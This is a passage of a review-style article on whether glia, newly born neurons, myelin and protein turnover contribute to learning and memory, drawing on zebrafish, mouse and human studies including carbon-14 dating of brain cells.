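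Even the fastest of these signals is too slow to follow individual impulses in a rapidly firing neuron, but astrocytes could still sum activity over a longer period or retain a trace of a recent event.

It is less clear how precisely an astrocyte can target synapses. One astrocyte contacts at least 100,000 synapses, so a calcium rise throughout the cell could affect all of them. Local rises could be more selective, but Yamamoto and Takano report that about 90% of the excitatory synapses that astrocytes wrap are enclosed together with neighbouring synapses. An astrocyte may therefore act mostly on clusters of synapses, whereas neurons can strengthen one synapse without changing the next.

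### Giving up in zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae swim along with moving scenery to hold their position. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues studied what larvae do when swimming no longer has any effect. In a virtual-reality set-up, they held each larva still in gel, with its tail free, above a moving pattern of stripes. Normally the pattern responded to the tail as if the fish were moving forward. When the researchers switched off this response, the fish first struggled harder and then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

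Each failure made certain neurons in the hindbrain release noradrenaline. Calcium rose in radial astrocytes, which resemble mammalian astrocytes. According to Asher and Goshen, the rise was proportional to the number of failed attempts. Preventing this rise stopped the fish from giving up, and causing it artificially made them give up. Janelia, the research campus where the team worked, reports that normal fish rarely paused, while those with overactive astrocytes were passive more than half the time.

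Chen and colleagues, also in Ahrens's group, then worked out how astrocytes stop the fish from swimming. A drug that blocks alpha-1 receptors made the fish much less likely to give up but left the initial struggle unchanged (14 treated fish, 16 controls). A beta blocker weakened the struggle. Noradrenaline therefore increases effort quickly and later, through astrocytes, stops it.

The delayed effect depends on ATP. Using a fluorescent sensor, the group saw ATP rise around astrocytes after failed swims. The sensor could not show which cells had released the ATP, so the group added a pump that removes calcium from astrocytes only. This reduced the ATP signal and shortened the pauses. Activating astrocytes raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons, so astrocytes can release it without neuronal activity.

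Enzymes outside the cells then turned the ATP into adenosine, which activated neurons that suppress swimming. Blocking one of these enzymes made the fish less likely to give up (16 fish in each group), as did caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors. Each drug may have other effects, but interference at so many steps is unlikely to have produced the same result for unrelated reasons.

In this circuit, astrocytes do more than make neuronal signalling possible. Their calcium signal is a short-term record of how often the fish has failed, and the fish's next action depends on it. The record is very simple and fades within a minute or so. A neuron that added up the same noradrenaline signals could presumably keep this record, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a circuit needs an astrocyte to do so.

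### Noradrenaline in the mouse hippocampus

A companion study, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether noradrenaline also works through astrocytes in mammals, using recordings from slices of adult mouse hippocampus. Noradrenaline weakened the excitatory synapses there by making the sending neurons less likely to release transmitter. Neuroscientists had long assumed that it acted directly on those neurons.

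The group deleted the relevant alpha-1 receptor from either neurons or astrocytes. Noradrenaline weakened the synapses as usual after the deletion from neurons, but had no effect after the deletion from astrocytes. The deletions were incomplete. A DNA test on sorted cells showed that the unmodified gene was reduced by only 46% in neurons and 37% in astrocytes, but the reduction in astrocytes was enough to abolish both their calcium response and the effect on synapses.

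Other methods gave less complete results. When a protein that interferes with receptor signalling inside astrocytes cut their calcium response to noradrenaline by about 75%, noradrenaline still had about a fifth of its usual effect on synapses. Lefton and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to the incomplete block, but acknowledge that noradrenaline might also act directly on neurons to a small extent.

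Adenosine was again the final messenger. Noradrenaline did not weaken synapses in slices from mice that lacked an enzyme needed to make adenosine outside cells, but adenosine itself still did. Adenosine acts through different receptors in mice and fish, though, and in fish it excites the swim-suppressing neurons.

Lefton and colleagues tested one type of synapse in slices, so they could not measure behaviour. Their results still expose a weakness in the standard account of learning. If an astrocyte's response to noradrenaline can change the strength of a synapse, the activity of the two connected neurons is not enough to predict that strength. In these experiments, however, the synapses recovered within about two minutes once the researchers stopped stimulating the noradrenaline fibres, so the astrocytes had changed them only temporarily.

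### Activating astrocytes during learning

Several groups have tested whether astrocytes affect memory by activating them artificially while mice learn. Squires and Park (2025), in *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, describe experiments in which researchers gave hippocampal astrocytes an engineered receptor that responds only to a particular drug. Activating a calcium-raising receptor during fear training improved memory soon afterwards. Activating the same kind of receptor in neurons made memory worse, so the benefit did not come simply from stimulating the hippocampus. Activating a different receptor in astrocytes impaired later recall and weakened communication between the hippocampus and the cortex.

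In other experiments, however, activating astrocytes impaired memory. Asher and Goshen describe a study in which researchers used light to activate hippocampal astrocytes during the first hour after training. The mice later showed less fear, unless they had also received a drug that blocks an adenosine receptor. In the central amygdala, activating astrocytes with an engineered receptor also impaired fear memory. Whether activation improves or impairs memory evidently depends on the region, the timing and the method. Asher and Goshen warn that light does not reproduce natural activity in astrocytes.

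These experiments support the claim that astrocytes can modulate learning. They provide little evidence about memory storage, because the researchers activated astrocytes throughout a region, regardless of what the animal had learned.

Experiments on lactate come closer to a substitution test. Astrocytes hold almost all of the brain's glycogen, an energy reserve, and break it down into lactate that neurons can use. Asher and Goshen list several studies in which blocking this process impaired learning. Injecting lactate into the brain restored memory, as did two other fuels, pyruvate and a ketone body. An injection delivers fuel without a pattern that could represent a particular experience. Lactate also switches on genes involved in plasticity, so it may be a signal as well as a fuel, but an outside supply appears to replace it in both roles. Astrocytes therefore provide an enabling condition,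 at least for this function.

### Astrocytes tagged during learning

If astrocytes store memories, different memories must correspond to different astrocytes or to different states of the same astrocytes. Researchers have looked for this using a method from work on neuronal engrams. Active cells often switch on the gene *Fos*, and genetic tools can tag the cells that do so during a chosen period. Researchers can later activate or silence the tagged cells.

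In 2024 Williamson and colleagues reported that fear training switched on *Fos* in a small subset of hippocampal astrocytes. According to Squires and Park, engram neurons lay within the territories of these astrocytes. Deleting *Fos* from astrocytes reduced long-term potentiation and impaired memory of the place where the shock had occurred. When Williamson's group reactivated the tagged astrocytes in a different place, the mice behaved as if they remembered the shock.

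Some researchers call such a set of astrocytes an "astroengram". These astrocytes fit the definition of an engram, but cells can meet that definition without storing the memory's content. A tagged astrocyte sits beside engram neurons, so activating it might bring back the memory only by making those neurons fire.

The same objection applies to evidence from recordings. Squires and Park describe a study in which researchers could estimate a mouse's position more accurately from neurons and astrocytes together than from neurons alone. The astrocytes therefore carried some information that the recorded neurons did not. But that information could have come from neurons the researchers didn't record, and astrocytes also respond to movement. In another experiment, reactivating engram neurons in the dentate gyrus produced calcium activity in astrocytes further along the pathway, similar to the activity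 seen in natural recall. Neurons can evidently cause at least part of this astrocyte activity.

### A trace that lasts for days

Dewa and colleagues looked for similar astrocytes across the whole brain and found a different pattern. They let mice explore a box for 15 minutes a day on three days. On the fourth day the mice received three mild foot shocks in the box, and a day later they returned to it for three minutes. Some mice received the tagging drug just after the shocks and others after the return visit. The main comparison used four mice in each of these groups, four that were shocked but not returned to the box, and six that were never shocked.

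Neurons switched on *Fos* during both training and recall. Astrocytes rarely did so during training, but many did during recall, particularly in the amygdala. Tagging, which collects activity over several hours, labelled more than 30 times as many astrocytes after recall as after training, whereas a snapshot of gene activity showed about a twofold difference.

The three days of exploration probably explain much of the conflict with Williamson and colleagues, who trained mice in an unfamiliar box. When Dewa and colleagues did the same, *Fos* appeared in many astrocytes, including those in the hippocampus. Bakr and Salama (2026), in *Beyond neurons*, argue that this reconciles the two studies. The astrocytes tagged in the unfamiliar box may still have been relevant to memory, since a new place is part of what the mouse has to learn.

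Dewa and colleagues propose a two-step mechanism, which they call priming and recall. In priming, a frightening experience causes astrocytes in the amygdala to make more noradrenaline receptors over the following day. Activity of the gene for the beta receptor roughly doubled, stayed high for three days and had returned to normal by day 14. The gene for the alpha-1 receptor followed a different course, but the two were most active together one day after training, which was also when a return to the box recruited the most astrocytes.

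In the second step, recall combines activity in the amygdala's engram neurons with noradrenaline released by the locus coeruleus. After the mice returned to the box, the noradrenaline signal took 13.5 minutes to fall by half, compared with 4.3 minutes after a shock, and cAMP in the astrocytes rose steadily. Neither the long noradrenaline signal nor the steady rise in cAMP occurred in a different, harmless box.

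Several experiments suggest that both signals are necessary. Stimulating only the amygdala or only the locus coeruleus recruited few astrocytes, but stimulating both recruited many (four to six mice in each group). Silencing the locus coeruleus or the engram neurons during recall reduced the number of recruited astrocytes, as did deleting either noradrenaline receptor from astrocytes in the amygdala.

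The recruited astrocytes affected what the mice remembered later. When Dewa and colleagues suppressed receptor signalling in these astrocytes, the 11 treated mice froze less the next time they returned to the box, while 13 controls kept their fear. The treated astrocytes also made less of the protein IGFBP2, which influences synapses. Blocking IGFBP2 with an antibody after each of several recall sessions also weakened the memory.

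Giving astrocytes extra beta receptors strengthened their response and had the opposite effect, making the memory more persistent and less precise. After a single shock, mice with the extra receptors showed normal fear on their first return to the box but more fear than controls on their second (13 mice per group). After three shocks, they also froze more than controls in a different box. More of the engram neurons tagged at recall became active again in that box, though this was measured in only three mice per group.

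Dewa and colleagues conclude that the astrocytes probably do not hold the details of an experience, because disturbing them did not change the first recall. The silencing experiment gives little support for this, since the astrocytes could make the silencing protein only after that recall had recruited them. The experiment with extra receptors is better evidence, because the receptors were already in place when training began. Bakr and Salama state more firmly that astrocytes do not encode memory content, but a normal first recall is not enough to establish that.

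The timing is also evidence against storage in the primed astrocytes. Mice can remember a dangerous place for weeks, but expression of the beta-receptor gene returns to normal within two. Dewa and colleagues compare the priming to an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that makes certain connections easier to change later. Astrocytes may provide this trace in mice, but a trace can exist without them. Some machine-learning programs keep a fading record of recently used connections so that a later reward can adjust those connections.

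### Whether astrocytes normally release transmitters

Many accounts of astrocytes in learning assume gliotransmission, but researchers have long argued about whether it happens under normal conditions. Much of the supporting evidence came from brain slices or from artificial stimulation, which may make astrocytes release substances they otherwise would not. Researchers also have difficulty telling which cell released a molecule. Yamamoto and Takano note doubts about whether D-serine comes from astrocytes. In 2012, Lovatt and colleagues concluded that the adenosine that dampens excitatory activity came from neurons, not from ATP released by astrocytes.

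The strongest evidence against the idea that learning requires large calcium rises in astrocytes comes from mice without IP3R2, the main channel that releases stored calcium in these cells. These mice lack the large calcium rises that spread through the cell, yet according to Yamamoto and Takano they have largely normal long-term potentiation and complex behaviour.

However, Asher and Goshen cite a study in which deleting IP3R2 in mice impaired fear memory, spatial memory and the recognition of objects after a long delay. Some calcium signals also survive the deletion, because astrocytes have other channels and can let calcium in from outside the cell. Small, local rises in calcium may be enough to influence a synapse.

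Work by Dewa and colleagues suggests another reason why the mild effects of deleting IP3R2 cannot show that astrocytes are dispensable for learning. In cultured astrocytes, noradrenaline switched on *Fos* mainly through beta receptors and cAMP, even when a chemical had bound the calcium. In living mice, alpha-1 receptors, which raise calcium, also mattered. A mouse without IP3R2 has therefore lost one important astrocyte signal but not all of them.

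The zebrafish results are good evidence for gliotransmission because ATP rose while the animals were struggling naturally, and a calcium pump confined to astrocytes reduced this rise. They do not show whether mammalian astrocytes normally release glutamate or D-serine, and this may vary between astrocytes. De Ceglia and colleagues reported in 2023 that a specialised group of astrocytes releases glutamate. If so, experiments on other astrocytes could have correctly found none.

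Astrocytes could still matter for learning if gliotransmission turned out to be rare, because they would continue to take up glutamate, supply lactate and release proteins such as IGFBP2. Those functions would fit a role in modulating or supporting learning more easily than a role in storing memories.

### What would count as storage

Apart from the brief record of failure in zebrafish, the evidence so far fits better with astrocytes modulating memories than storing them. The main evidence for storage is that reactivating tagged astrocytes can trigger recall. Asher and Goshen describe another suggestive result, in which a tone began to cause calcium rises in astrocytes after mice learned to fear it. The response lasted as long as the memory and disappeared when the mice learned that the tone was harmless. But this learned change in astrocyte activity could simply follow a learned change in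 the neurons.

If silencing a set of cells impairs only one memory, that is weaker evidence that the cells store the memory when they are astrocytes than when they are neurons, because astrocytes may have this effect only through the neurons near them. For example, if a mouse fears two boxes and silencing some astrocytes removes its fear of only one, those astrocytes might store that memory, or they might surround the neurons that do.

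A better test would erase the lasting changes in those astrocytes after learning, leave the synapses between neurons unchanged, and then stimulate the engram neurons directly. If the memory came back, the neurons would have kept it and the astrocytes would have controlled access to it. If stimulation failed even though the neurons and their synapses were healthy, the astrocytes would have held something essential. Recalling any memory might require it, however, so the researchers would also need to show that other memories stored in the same tissue had survived.

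The reverse experiment would be more convincing. Researchers would undo the synaptic changes behind one memory, leave the astrocytes as they were, and see whether the memory returned without new training. If the astrocytes could restore the right pattern of synapses, they must have contained information about it. In both experiments, it is hard to change one kind of cell without disturbing the other, since silencing an astrocyte or altering its receptors also changes the chemical surroundings of its synapses.

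## Birth, death and replacement of brain cells

Astrocytes and microglia mostly act on existing connections between neurons. But brains also lose whole cells and make new ones, which could matter for learning too. A new neuron adds synapses to a circuit, and a new oligodendrocyte can change how fast signals travel through it. How much either could contribute depends first on how many cells an adult brain replaces.

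### Dating cells with carbon from bomb tests

Researchers usually find new cells in animals by injecting a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. They cannot give this chemical to healthy people because it can cause mutations. *Brain matter matters* (Yeung Wong, 2017) explains an alternative developed in Jonas Frisén's laboratory at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden.

The method relies on carbon-14, a rare radioactive form of carbon. Above-ground nuclear tests between 1955 and 1963 sharply raised its level in the atmosphere. After most testing countries agreed to stop, the level fell as the oceans and living things absorbed it. Very little has decayed, because carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years. Plants take it in as carbon dioxide, and people take it in by eating plants or the animals that feed on them. When a cell divides, it copies its DNA, and the new DNA contains carbon-14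 at about the same level as the atmosphere at the time. If the cell never divides again, its DNA keeps that level, which researchers can use to estimate when the cell formed.

To date brain cells, researchers take tissue after death and extract the cell nuclei. They label the nuclei of one cell type with antibodies, sort them by machine, and measure the carbon-14 in their DNA. The DNA of 15 cells contains only about one carbon-14 atom, so the method can give only an average age for a large population of cells.

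Someone born in 1930 began life with very little carbon-14. If this person's neurons contain more than the atmosphere did before 1955, some of them must have formed after that date. The same average carbon-14 level could result from a few very young cells or many slightly younger ones. Researchers therefore compare people born in different years and look for the pattern of cell birth and death that best fits all the measurements.

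Cells also replace small stretches of damaged DNA, which could make them look younger than they are. Spalding, Bergmann and colleagues (2013) argue in *Dynamics of hippocampal neurogenesis in adult humans* that this effect is too small to matter. They found no measurable new carbon in neurons from several other regions, even in neurons that had survived at the edge of a stroke, where DNA damage is heavy. Glia mixed in with the neurons would also make a sample look too young, so they corrected for impurities in the sorting.

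### How many cells an adult replaces

Most neurons in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, are as old as the person. In *Neocortical neurogenesis in humans is restricted to development*, Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues (2006) reached this conclusion from carbon-14 measurements. Spalding and colleagues confirmed that these neurons date from around birth. The same is true of the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. People replace less than 1% of its neurons in a century, if any.

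The hippocampus is different. Spalding and colleagues dated hippocampal neurons from 55 people aged 19 to 92. In their best-fitting model, 65% of the neurons were never replaced, while the other 35% were replaced at a rate of 1.75% a year. This amounts to about 700 new neurons a day in each hippocampus.

If every neuron in the renewing group is equally likely to die, the share of the original neurons still alive after ten years is e^(−0.0175 × 10), or about 0.84. New neurons have therefore replaced about 16% of the group, which is just under 6% of all hippocampal neurons. Multiplying the annual rate of 1.75% by ten gives 17.5%, which is slightly too high because some of the neurons that die are themselves replacements.

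The table applies the same calculation to other cells. The figures for microglia come from *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain* (Réu, Khosravi and colleagues, 2017).

| Human cells | Share that renews | Yearly replacement within that share | Replaced after ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, neocortex | none detected | none detected | none detected | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
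| Neurons, hippocampus | 35% | 1.75% | 16% | Spalding and colleagues |
| Non-neuronal cells, hippocampus | 51% | 3.5% | 30% | Spalding and colleagues |
| Oligodendrocytes, white matter | all | 0.32% | 3% | Yeung Wong |
| Oligodendrocytes, grey matter | all | 2.5% | 22% | Yeung Wong |
| Microglia, cortex | over 96% | 28% | 94% | Réu and colleagues |

These rates are uncertain. The share of hippocampal neurons that renews could be anywhere from 12% to 63%. Spalding and colleagues also found that neurons born in adulthood die sooner than those formed during development, with a half-life of 7.1 years. Much of the yearly replacement therefore involves recently formed neurons, and the oldest neurons probably disappear more slowly than the calculation implies. Even if neurons died at random, about a quarter of the original neurons in the renewing group would remain after 80 years. *Therapeutic modulation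 of neurogenesis to improve hippocampal plasticity and cognition*, a 2025 review, contradicts this estimate by describing the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that makes new neurons, as renewing completely over a lifetime.

Microglia are on average 4.2 years old, though a few last more than 20 years. Since people can remember events for decades, long-term memory cannot depend on the same microglia surviving. But microglia renew by dividing, so a new cell might inherit some of its parent's chemical state. Cells replace their proteins much faster than the brain replaces microglia, which raises a similar question about how memory lasts.

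There may be other exceptions to the rule that neurons last for life. *Evidence for postnatal neurogenesis in the human amygdala* reports signs of new neurons in five people aged 44 to 86. The finding needs to be replicated because the sample was so small.

### How a new neuron joins the hippocampus

According to *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans* (Ernst and Frisén, 2015), most mammals produce neurons throughout life in at least the hippocampus and the olfactory bulb. In the hippocampus, the new cells appear in the dentate gyrus, which receives signals from the cortex and passes them to a neighbouring area called CA3.

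In mice, stem cells at the inner edge of the dentate gyrus divide, and some of their descendants become granule cells, the main neurons there. During the first few weeks, a new granule cell extends dendrites towards the fibres from the cortex and an axon towards CA3. It then begins to form excitatory synapses, partly in competition with older neurons. Many new cells die at this stage, and those that receive more input are more likely to survive. Between about four and six weeks of age, the survivors strengthen their synapses more easily than older granule cells. After that, they gradually come to function like the older cells.

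A small number of new neurons could affect the whole hippocampus, because much of its input passes through the dentate gyrus. They could also make a circuit more adaptable, because young neurons are unusually adaptable themselves. Each neuron stays that way for only a few weeks, so the hippocampus would need a steady supply of new ones to maintain this effect.

### Telling similar memories apart

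Only a small share of granule cells fire at any one time. This may help the dentate gyrus represent two similar places with different sets of cells, a process called pattern separation. Several groups have proposed that new neurons are important for this process.

In 2009 Clelland and colleagues used X-rays to stop neurogenesis in the hippocampus of mice. The mice first visited one arm of a maze, then had to choose a different arm to get food. They did worse than normal mice when the two arms were close together, but just as well when they were far apart. X-rays can cause inflammation, so the group also blocked neurogenesis with a virus. These mice had similar trouble telling apart nearby locations on a touchscreen.

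Raising neurogenesis had the opposite effect. In 2011 Sahay and colleagues genetically prevented many new neurons in mice from dying. The mice became better at distinguishing a box where they received shocks from a similar, safe box, but they were no better at ordinary spatial learning. This suggests that the extra neurons did not simply make the mice healthier or more alert, which should have improved other kinds of learning too.

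Groves and colleagues (2013), however, engineered rats in which a drug removed 98% of new neurons, and these rats were as good as controls at separating nearby arms of a maze, finding a hidden platform in a pool, and learning to fear a place. The group also combined earlier studies and found no reliable effect on spatial memory, but noted that the studies differed greatly. New neurons probably help mice to separate similar memories in some conditions, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that even rodents generally need them for this.

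### How new neurons cause forgetting

New neurons may also disrupt existing memories. In *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy*, Akers and colleagues (2014) tested whether this disruption explains why infant mice forget much faster than adults. According to the summary of their results in *Involvement of Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis in Learning and Forgetting*, pups about 17 days old, which produce many more new neurons than adults, soon lost their fear of a place where they had received foot shocks. Adults still remembered it six weeks later.

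The group then changed the rate of neurogenesis after training. Adult mice with a running wheel produced more new neurons and forgot more of their fear. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant that also increases neurogenesis, had the same effect. When the researchers reduced neurogenesis in pups, the pups remembered for longer.

Guinea pigs and degus, a South American rodent, form most of their granule cells before birth, and their young did not show this rapid forgetting. When Akers and colleagues used the drug memantine to raise neurogenesis after training, the animals forgot as well.

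Running and drugs affect much more than neurogenesis, so other changes could have weakened the memories. *Memory Traces Diminished by Exercise Affect New Learning as Proactive Facilitation* cites experiments that addressed this problem by using genetic methods to block the extra neurogenesis that exercise causes. Exercise then caused less forgetting. Scott, Terstege and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to rats and to several tasks in *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*.

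The likely explanation is that new neurons alter the pathway on which recall depends. They form synapses with cells in CA3 and compete with older granule cells, so a familiar place may no longer activate the same pattern of cells as it did during learning. In line with this, Evans, Terstege and colleagues (2022), in *Neurogenesis mediated plasticity is associated with reduced neuronal activity in CA1*, found that raising neurogenesis reduced activity during recall in CA1, which receives signals from CA3.

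A memory may still exist even when the animal cannot recall it. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate the engram neurons behind a forgotten memory from infancy, and the memory returned. In this case, at least, the animal had forgotten because it could not access the memory.

The same review notes that raising neurogenesis weakens recent fear memories but spares older ones. *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023) describes how memories that at first depend on the hippocampus come to rely more on the prefrontal cortex over several weeks. A change in the hippocampus would therefore do less damage to an older memory.

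Whether new neurons help to keep memories apart or cause forgetting probably depends on timing. Neurons that are a few weeks old when an animal learns something can help to store it separately from similar memories, while neurons that join the circuit afterwards can disrupt the connections that support it. Evans and colleagues note that this forgetting can make later learning easier, presumably because old associations interfere less with new ones. As with the forgetting that depends on microglia, the experiments show that new neurons affect how long memories last, but that mice can form the memories with few of them.

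### The dispute over adult humans

In 1998 Eriksson and colleagues found labelled new neurons in the hippocampus of cancer patients who had received a DNA-labelling chemical for medical reasons. Carbon-14 measurements by Spalding and colleagues later suggested that adults produce new neurons at roughly the rate of a nine-month-old mouse. Two papers published within weeks of each other in 2018 reached opposite conclusions about whether the adult human hippocampus produces new neurons.

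Sorrells and colleagues looked for young neurons using antibodies to doublecortin and other proteins that these cells make. The number of young neurons fell sharply during the first year of life, and only a few isolated ones remained at ages 7 and 13. The group found none in 17 adults without epilepsy or in tissue surgically removed from 12 adults with epilepsy. Arturo Alvarez-Buylla, who led the laboratory, concluded in the Kavli Foundation's *Birth of New Neurons in the Human Hippocampus Ends in Childhood* that any neurogenesis in adults must be extremely rare.

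Boldrini and colleagues examined the hippocampus in 28 people aged 14 to 79 who had been free of brain disease. They reported thousands of young neurons even in the oldest people and little decline with age.

The two results differ too much for chance to explain. Spalding and colleagues estimate that each day the adult dentate gyrus adds new neurons equal to 0.004% of its total. If a young human neuron makes doublecortin for a month, as in mice, about one granule cell in 800 should contain it at any time. Human neurons may mature more slowly, in which case the proportion should be higher. Such cells should be easy to find in tissue that preserves the protein well.

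How the tissue was preserved is therefore central to the dispute. Doublecortin breaks down after death, and long storage in fixative can stop antibodies from detecting it. In 2019 Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues found many young neurons in adult brains when they carefully controlled fixation, but far fewer in tissue from the same brains that was fixed for longer. Poor preservation could explain some negative results. It seems less likely to explain those of Sorrells and colleagues, who detected young neurons in infants and whose surgical samples had spent little time without blood, although epilepsy might have reduced neurogenesis in the patients who provided those samples. Critics of the positive results argue that antibodies to doublecortin can also mark cells that are not new neurons.

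Newer studies measure gene activity in individual cell nuclei, so they do not depend on one protein. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues found gene activity typical of immature neurons in adults, while Franjic and colleagues found almost no sign of neurogenesis. Even a large number of immature neurons would not imply a high birth rate, because neurons that take years to mature could have formed long before.

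Dumitru and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the dividing cells that produce neurons. They studied tissue from people aged 0 to 78, selected nuclei that showed signs of division, and used machine learning to compare the adult cells with those of children. They found dividing precursor cells in the dentate gyrus of adults. Some adults had many of these cells and others had hardly any. The study came from Frisén's laboratory, which also produced the carbon-14 estimate, so confirmation by another group would be valuable.

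These results make it likely that at least some adults produce new hippocampal neurons, but the rate is still uncertain. Finding precursor cells does not show how many of their descendants survive and join a circuit. Carbon-14 dating comes closest to measuring that, but the estimate of 700 new neurons a day comes from a single set of brains.

Nobody has selectively stopped neurogenesis in people. Radiotherapy to the head kills dividing cells and often impairs memory, but it also damages white matter and blood vessels.

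### Mammals that manage without

Species with little or no adult neurogenesis provide another test of whether memory needs it. Amrein and colleagues (2007) looked for young neurons in the hippocampus of a dozen bat species and found none in most and few in the rest. Yet some bats navigate over long distances and return to the same feeding sites. Patzke and colleagues (2015) found no sign of adult neurogenesis in the hippocampus of porpoises and minke whales. Dolphins, which are close relatives of porpoises, can recognise the calls of former companions after 20 years apart.

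Rodents add neurons to the olfactory bulb throughout life, and some experiments have linked these new neurons to learning about smells. People replace almost none of their olfactory bulb neurons, but adults can still learn to tell wines or perfumes apart.

Memory in general therefore doesn't require adult neurogenesis, even in mammals. The comparison is less informative about pattern separation, because researchers have not compared bats with and without new neurons on the tasks they use for mice. Whales and bats may also have evolved other ways to do what new neurons do in mice. New neurons would then be one solution among several, just as other cells might prune synapses when microglia are absent.

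### Myelin and the timing of signals

New oligodendrocytes change how long a signal takes to cross a circuit. They produce myelin, which covers an axon in segments separated by small gaps. Myelin reduces how much current leaks through the axon's membrane and how much charge is needed to change the membrane's voltage. The neuron then has to regenerate the impulse only at the gaps, so the impulse travels much faster.

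The effect can be large. An impulse takes 100 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres at 1 metre a second, but only 10 milliseconds at 10 metres a second. Raising the speed from 10 to 11 metres a second saves a further 0.9 milliseconds. Even this small difference could matter, because some neurons respond mainly to signals that arrive almost together. At many synapses, when the two neurons fire within a few tens of milliseconds of each other, their order also affects whether the connection strengthens or weakens.

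The fastest conduction is not always best. Yeung Wong gives the example of birds, which locate a sound by comparing signals from their two ears. Some axons in the brainstem split into a short branch to one side and a much longer branch to the other. The longer branch is thicker and has longer segments of myelin, so signals can reach the ends of both branches at the same time. In principle, a brain could learn by adjusting conduction times, even if the strength of every synapse stayed the same.

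Training seems to change white matter. Yeung Wong cites a study in which adults practised juggling for six weeks. Brain scans then showed a change of about 5% in how water diffuses through a white-matter region that helps to guide movement by sight. This diffusion depends on the thickness and density of axons as well as on myelin. In a more direct experiment, Gibson and colleagues (2014) used light to activate neurons in the mouse premotor cortex. The mice made more oligodendrocytes there, their myelin became thicker and their movement changed.

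### Blocking new myelin

McKenzie and colleagues (2014) tested whether learning a movement requires new oligodendrocytes. They deleted *Myrf*, a gene that oligodendrocytes need to mature, from the precursor cells of adult mice, which stopped forming new oligodendrocytes but kept those they already had. The mice then practised running on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs, and they learned more slowly than controls. Mice that had mastered the wheel before the deletion still ran well afterwards, so the deletion had not simply made the mice clumsy. New oligodendrocytes were therefore important for learning the skill but not for performing it.

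In later work by the same laboratory, the difference appeared within the first few hours of practice. This is surprisingly early if the benefit comes from finished myelin. Perhaps a cell that has just begun to wrap an axon already affects it, or newly maturing cells help neurons in some other way.

In 2020, two groups found that mice unable to form new oligodendrocytes had weaker memories. Pan and colleagues removed *Myrf* from the precursor cells of mice, then trained the mice to fear a place. The mice remembered it normally at first but less well a month later. A drug that promotes myelin formation strengthened this long-term memory in normal mice. Steadman and colleagues found that mice without new oligodendrocytes could learn where to find a hidden platform in a pool, but later remembered it less well. Their memory of a frightening place was also weaker. Fear learning brought certain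 rhythms in the hippocampus and cortex into closer coordination in normal mice, but not in mice without new oligodendrocytes.

All these experiments deleted the same gene, *Myrf*, so an unknown side effect of the deletion could have influenced every result. Also in 2020, Wang and colleagues deleted a different gene, *Olig2*, from the precursor cells of young mice and again found that spatial memory was impaired, which makes a side effect a less likely explanation. In 2023 Shimizu and colleagues found that mice without *Myrf* improved much less with practice on mazes that test short-term spatial memory.

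It is less clear how new myelin preserves a memory. It might synchronise distant brain regions, as the coordinated rhythms suggest. It might also make circuits more stable, since *Hormonal Regulation of Oligodendrogenesis I* notes that proteins in myelin stop axons from sprouting. These were removal experiments, and none altered the signal delay on a chosen set of axons and then restored it, so they cannot establish that the arrangement of new myelin contains information about what the animal learned.

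Another concern is that blocking new oligodendrocytes in young adult mice also interrupts the last part of development, because these mice are still building their myelin. *Remarkable Stability of Myelinating Oligodendrocytes in Mice* estimates that mice under three months old produce oligodendrocytes in the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, at a rate of about 43% of the existing population a year. By about ten months the rate falls to 5.5%. According to *Myelin Dynamics Throughout Life*, the density of oligodendrocytes in the mouse cortex nearly doubles between young adulthood and middle age.

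Yeung Wong reports that the human corpus callosum has 98.5% of its final number of oligodendrocytes after the age of nine. If 0.32% of these cells are new each year from then on, only about one in 2,700 would be new after six weeks of juggling practice, too few to explain a 5% change in white matter. A brief local burst of new cells is possible, but the average rate makes it unlikely that new cells account for most such changes.

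Existing oligodendrocytes could be responsible instead. Yeung Wong found that the carbon in human myelin matched that in the atmosphere around the time of death, even though the cells that had made the myelin were decades old. Old oligodendrocytes evidently keep rebuilding their myelin, and could make it thicker or thinner in the process. There is more scope for new cells in grey matter, where oligodendrocytes accumulate into the fourth decade of life and then turn over at about 2.5% a year. The mouse experiments may therefore be a poor guide to whether people need new cells to change their myelin, even if they are a fair guide to how much such changes matter.

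### Learning with old neurons

Adults learn new words, faces and facts with a neocortex whose neurons have been there since around birth. New cells may contribute to learning in the hippocampus or the white matter, but the neocortex can change its connections without replacing its neurons. Keeping the same neurons may even help it retain memories for decades. The clearest case for useful neuronal turnover comes from the hippocampus, and many memories depend less on the hippocampus as the memories age.

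Rodents without new neurons can still learn to fear a place, though mice without them may confuse places that closely resemble each other. Mice without new oligodendrocytes can also learn to fear a place and can perform skills they already have, but they are slow to learn difficult movements and lose some memories over the weeks after they form. The evidence is more consistent for the deficits that follow the loss of new oligodendrocytes.

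New neurons are useful because they change more easily than existing ones, and new myelin helps by adjusting the delay on a connection. A computer model can include adaptable units and adjustable delays from the start, so it would not need cells to be born or die.

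## Replacement of molecules and memory inside cells

A neuron in the neocortex can live as long as the person, but it replaces almost all of its molecules in that time, including the proteins that set the strength of each synapse. In 1984 Francis Crick pointed out that this makes long-term memory hard to explain. If learning changes proteins that last only days or weeks, a memory can last for decades only if something passes the change on to their replacements.

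### How quickly synaptic proteins disappear

Researchers can time this replacement by supplying a labelled amino acid and measuring how fast it appears in each protein. *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* gives results for 191 proteins in cultured neurons. Nearly all had half-lives of two to five days, and the neurons replaced about 0.7% of their synaptic protein every hour, or roughly 15% a day. *The roles of protein expression in synaptic plasticity and memory consolidation* cites half-lives from other methods, ranging from several hours for some proteins to weeks for others.

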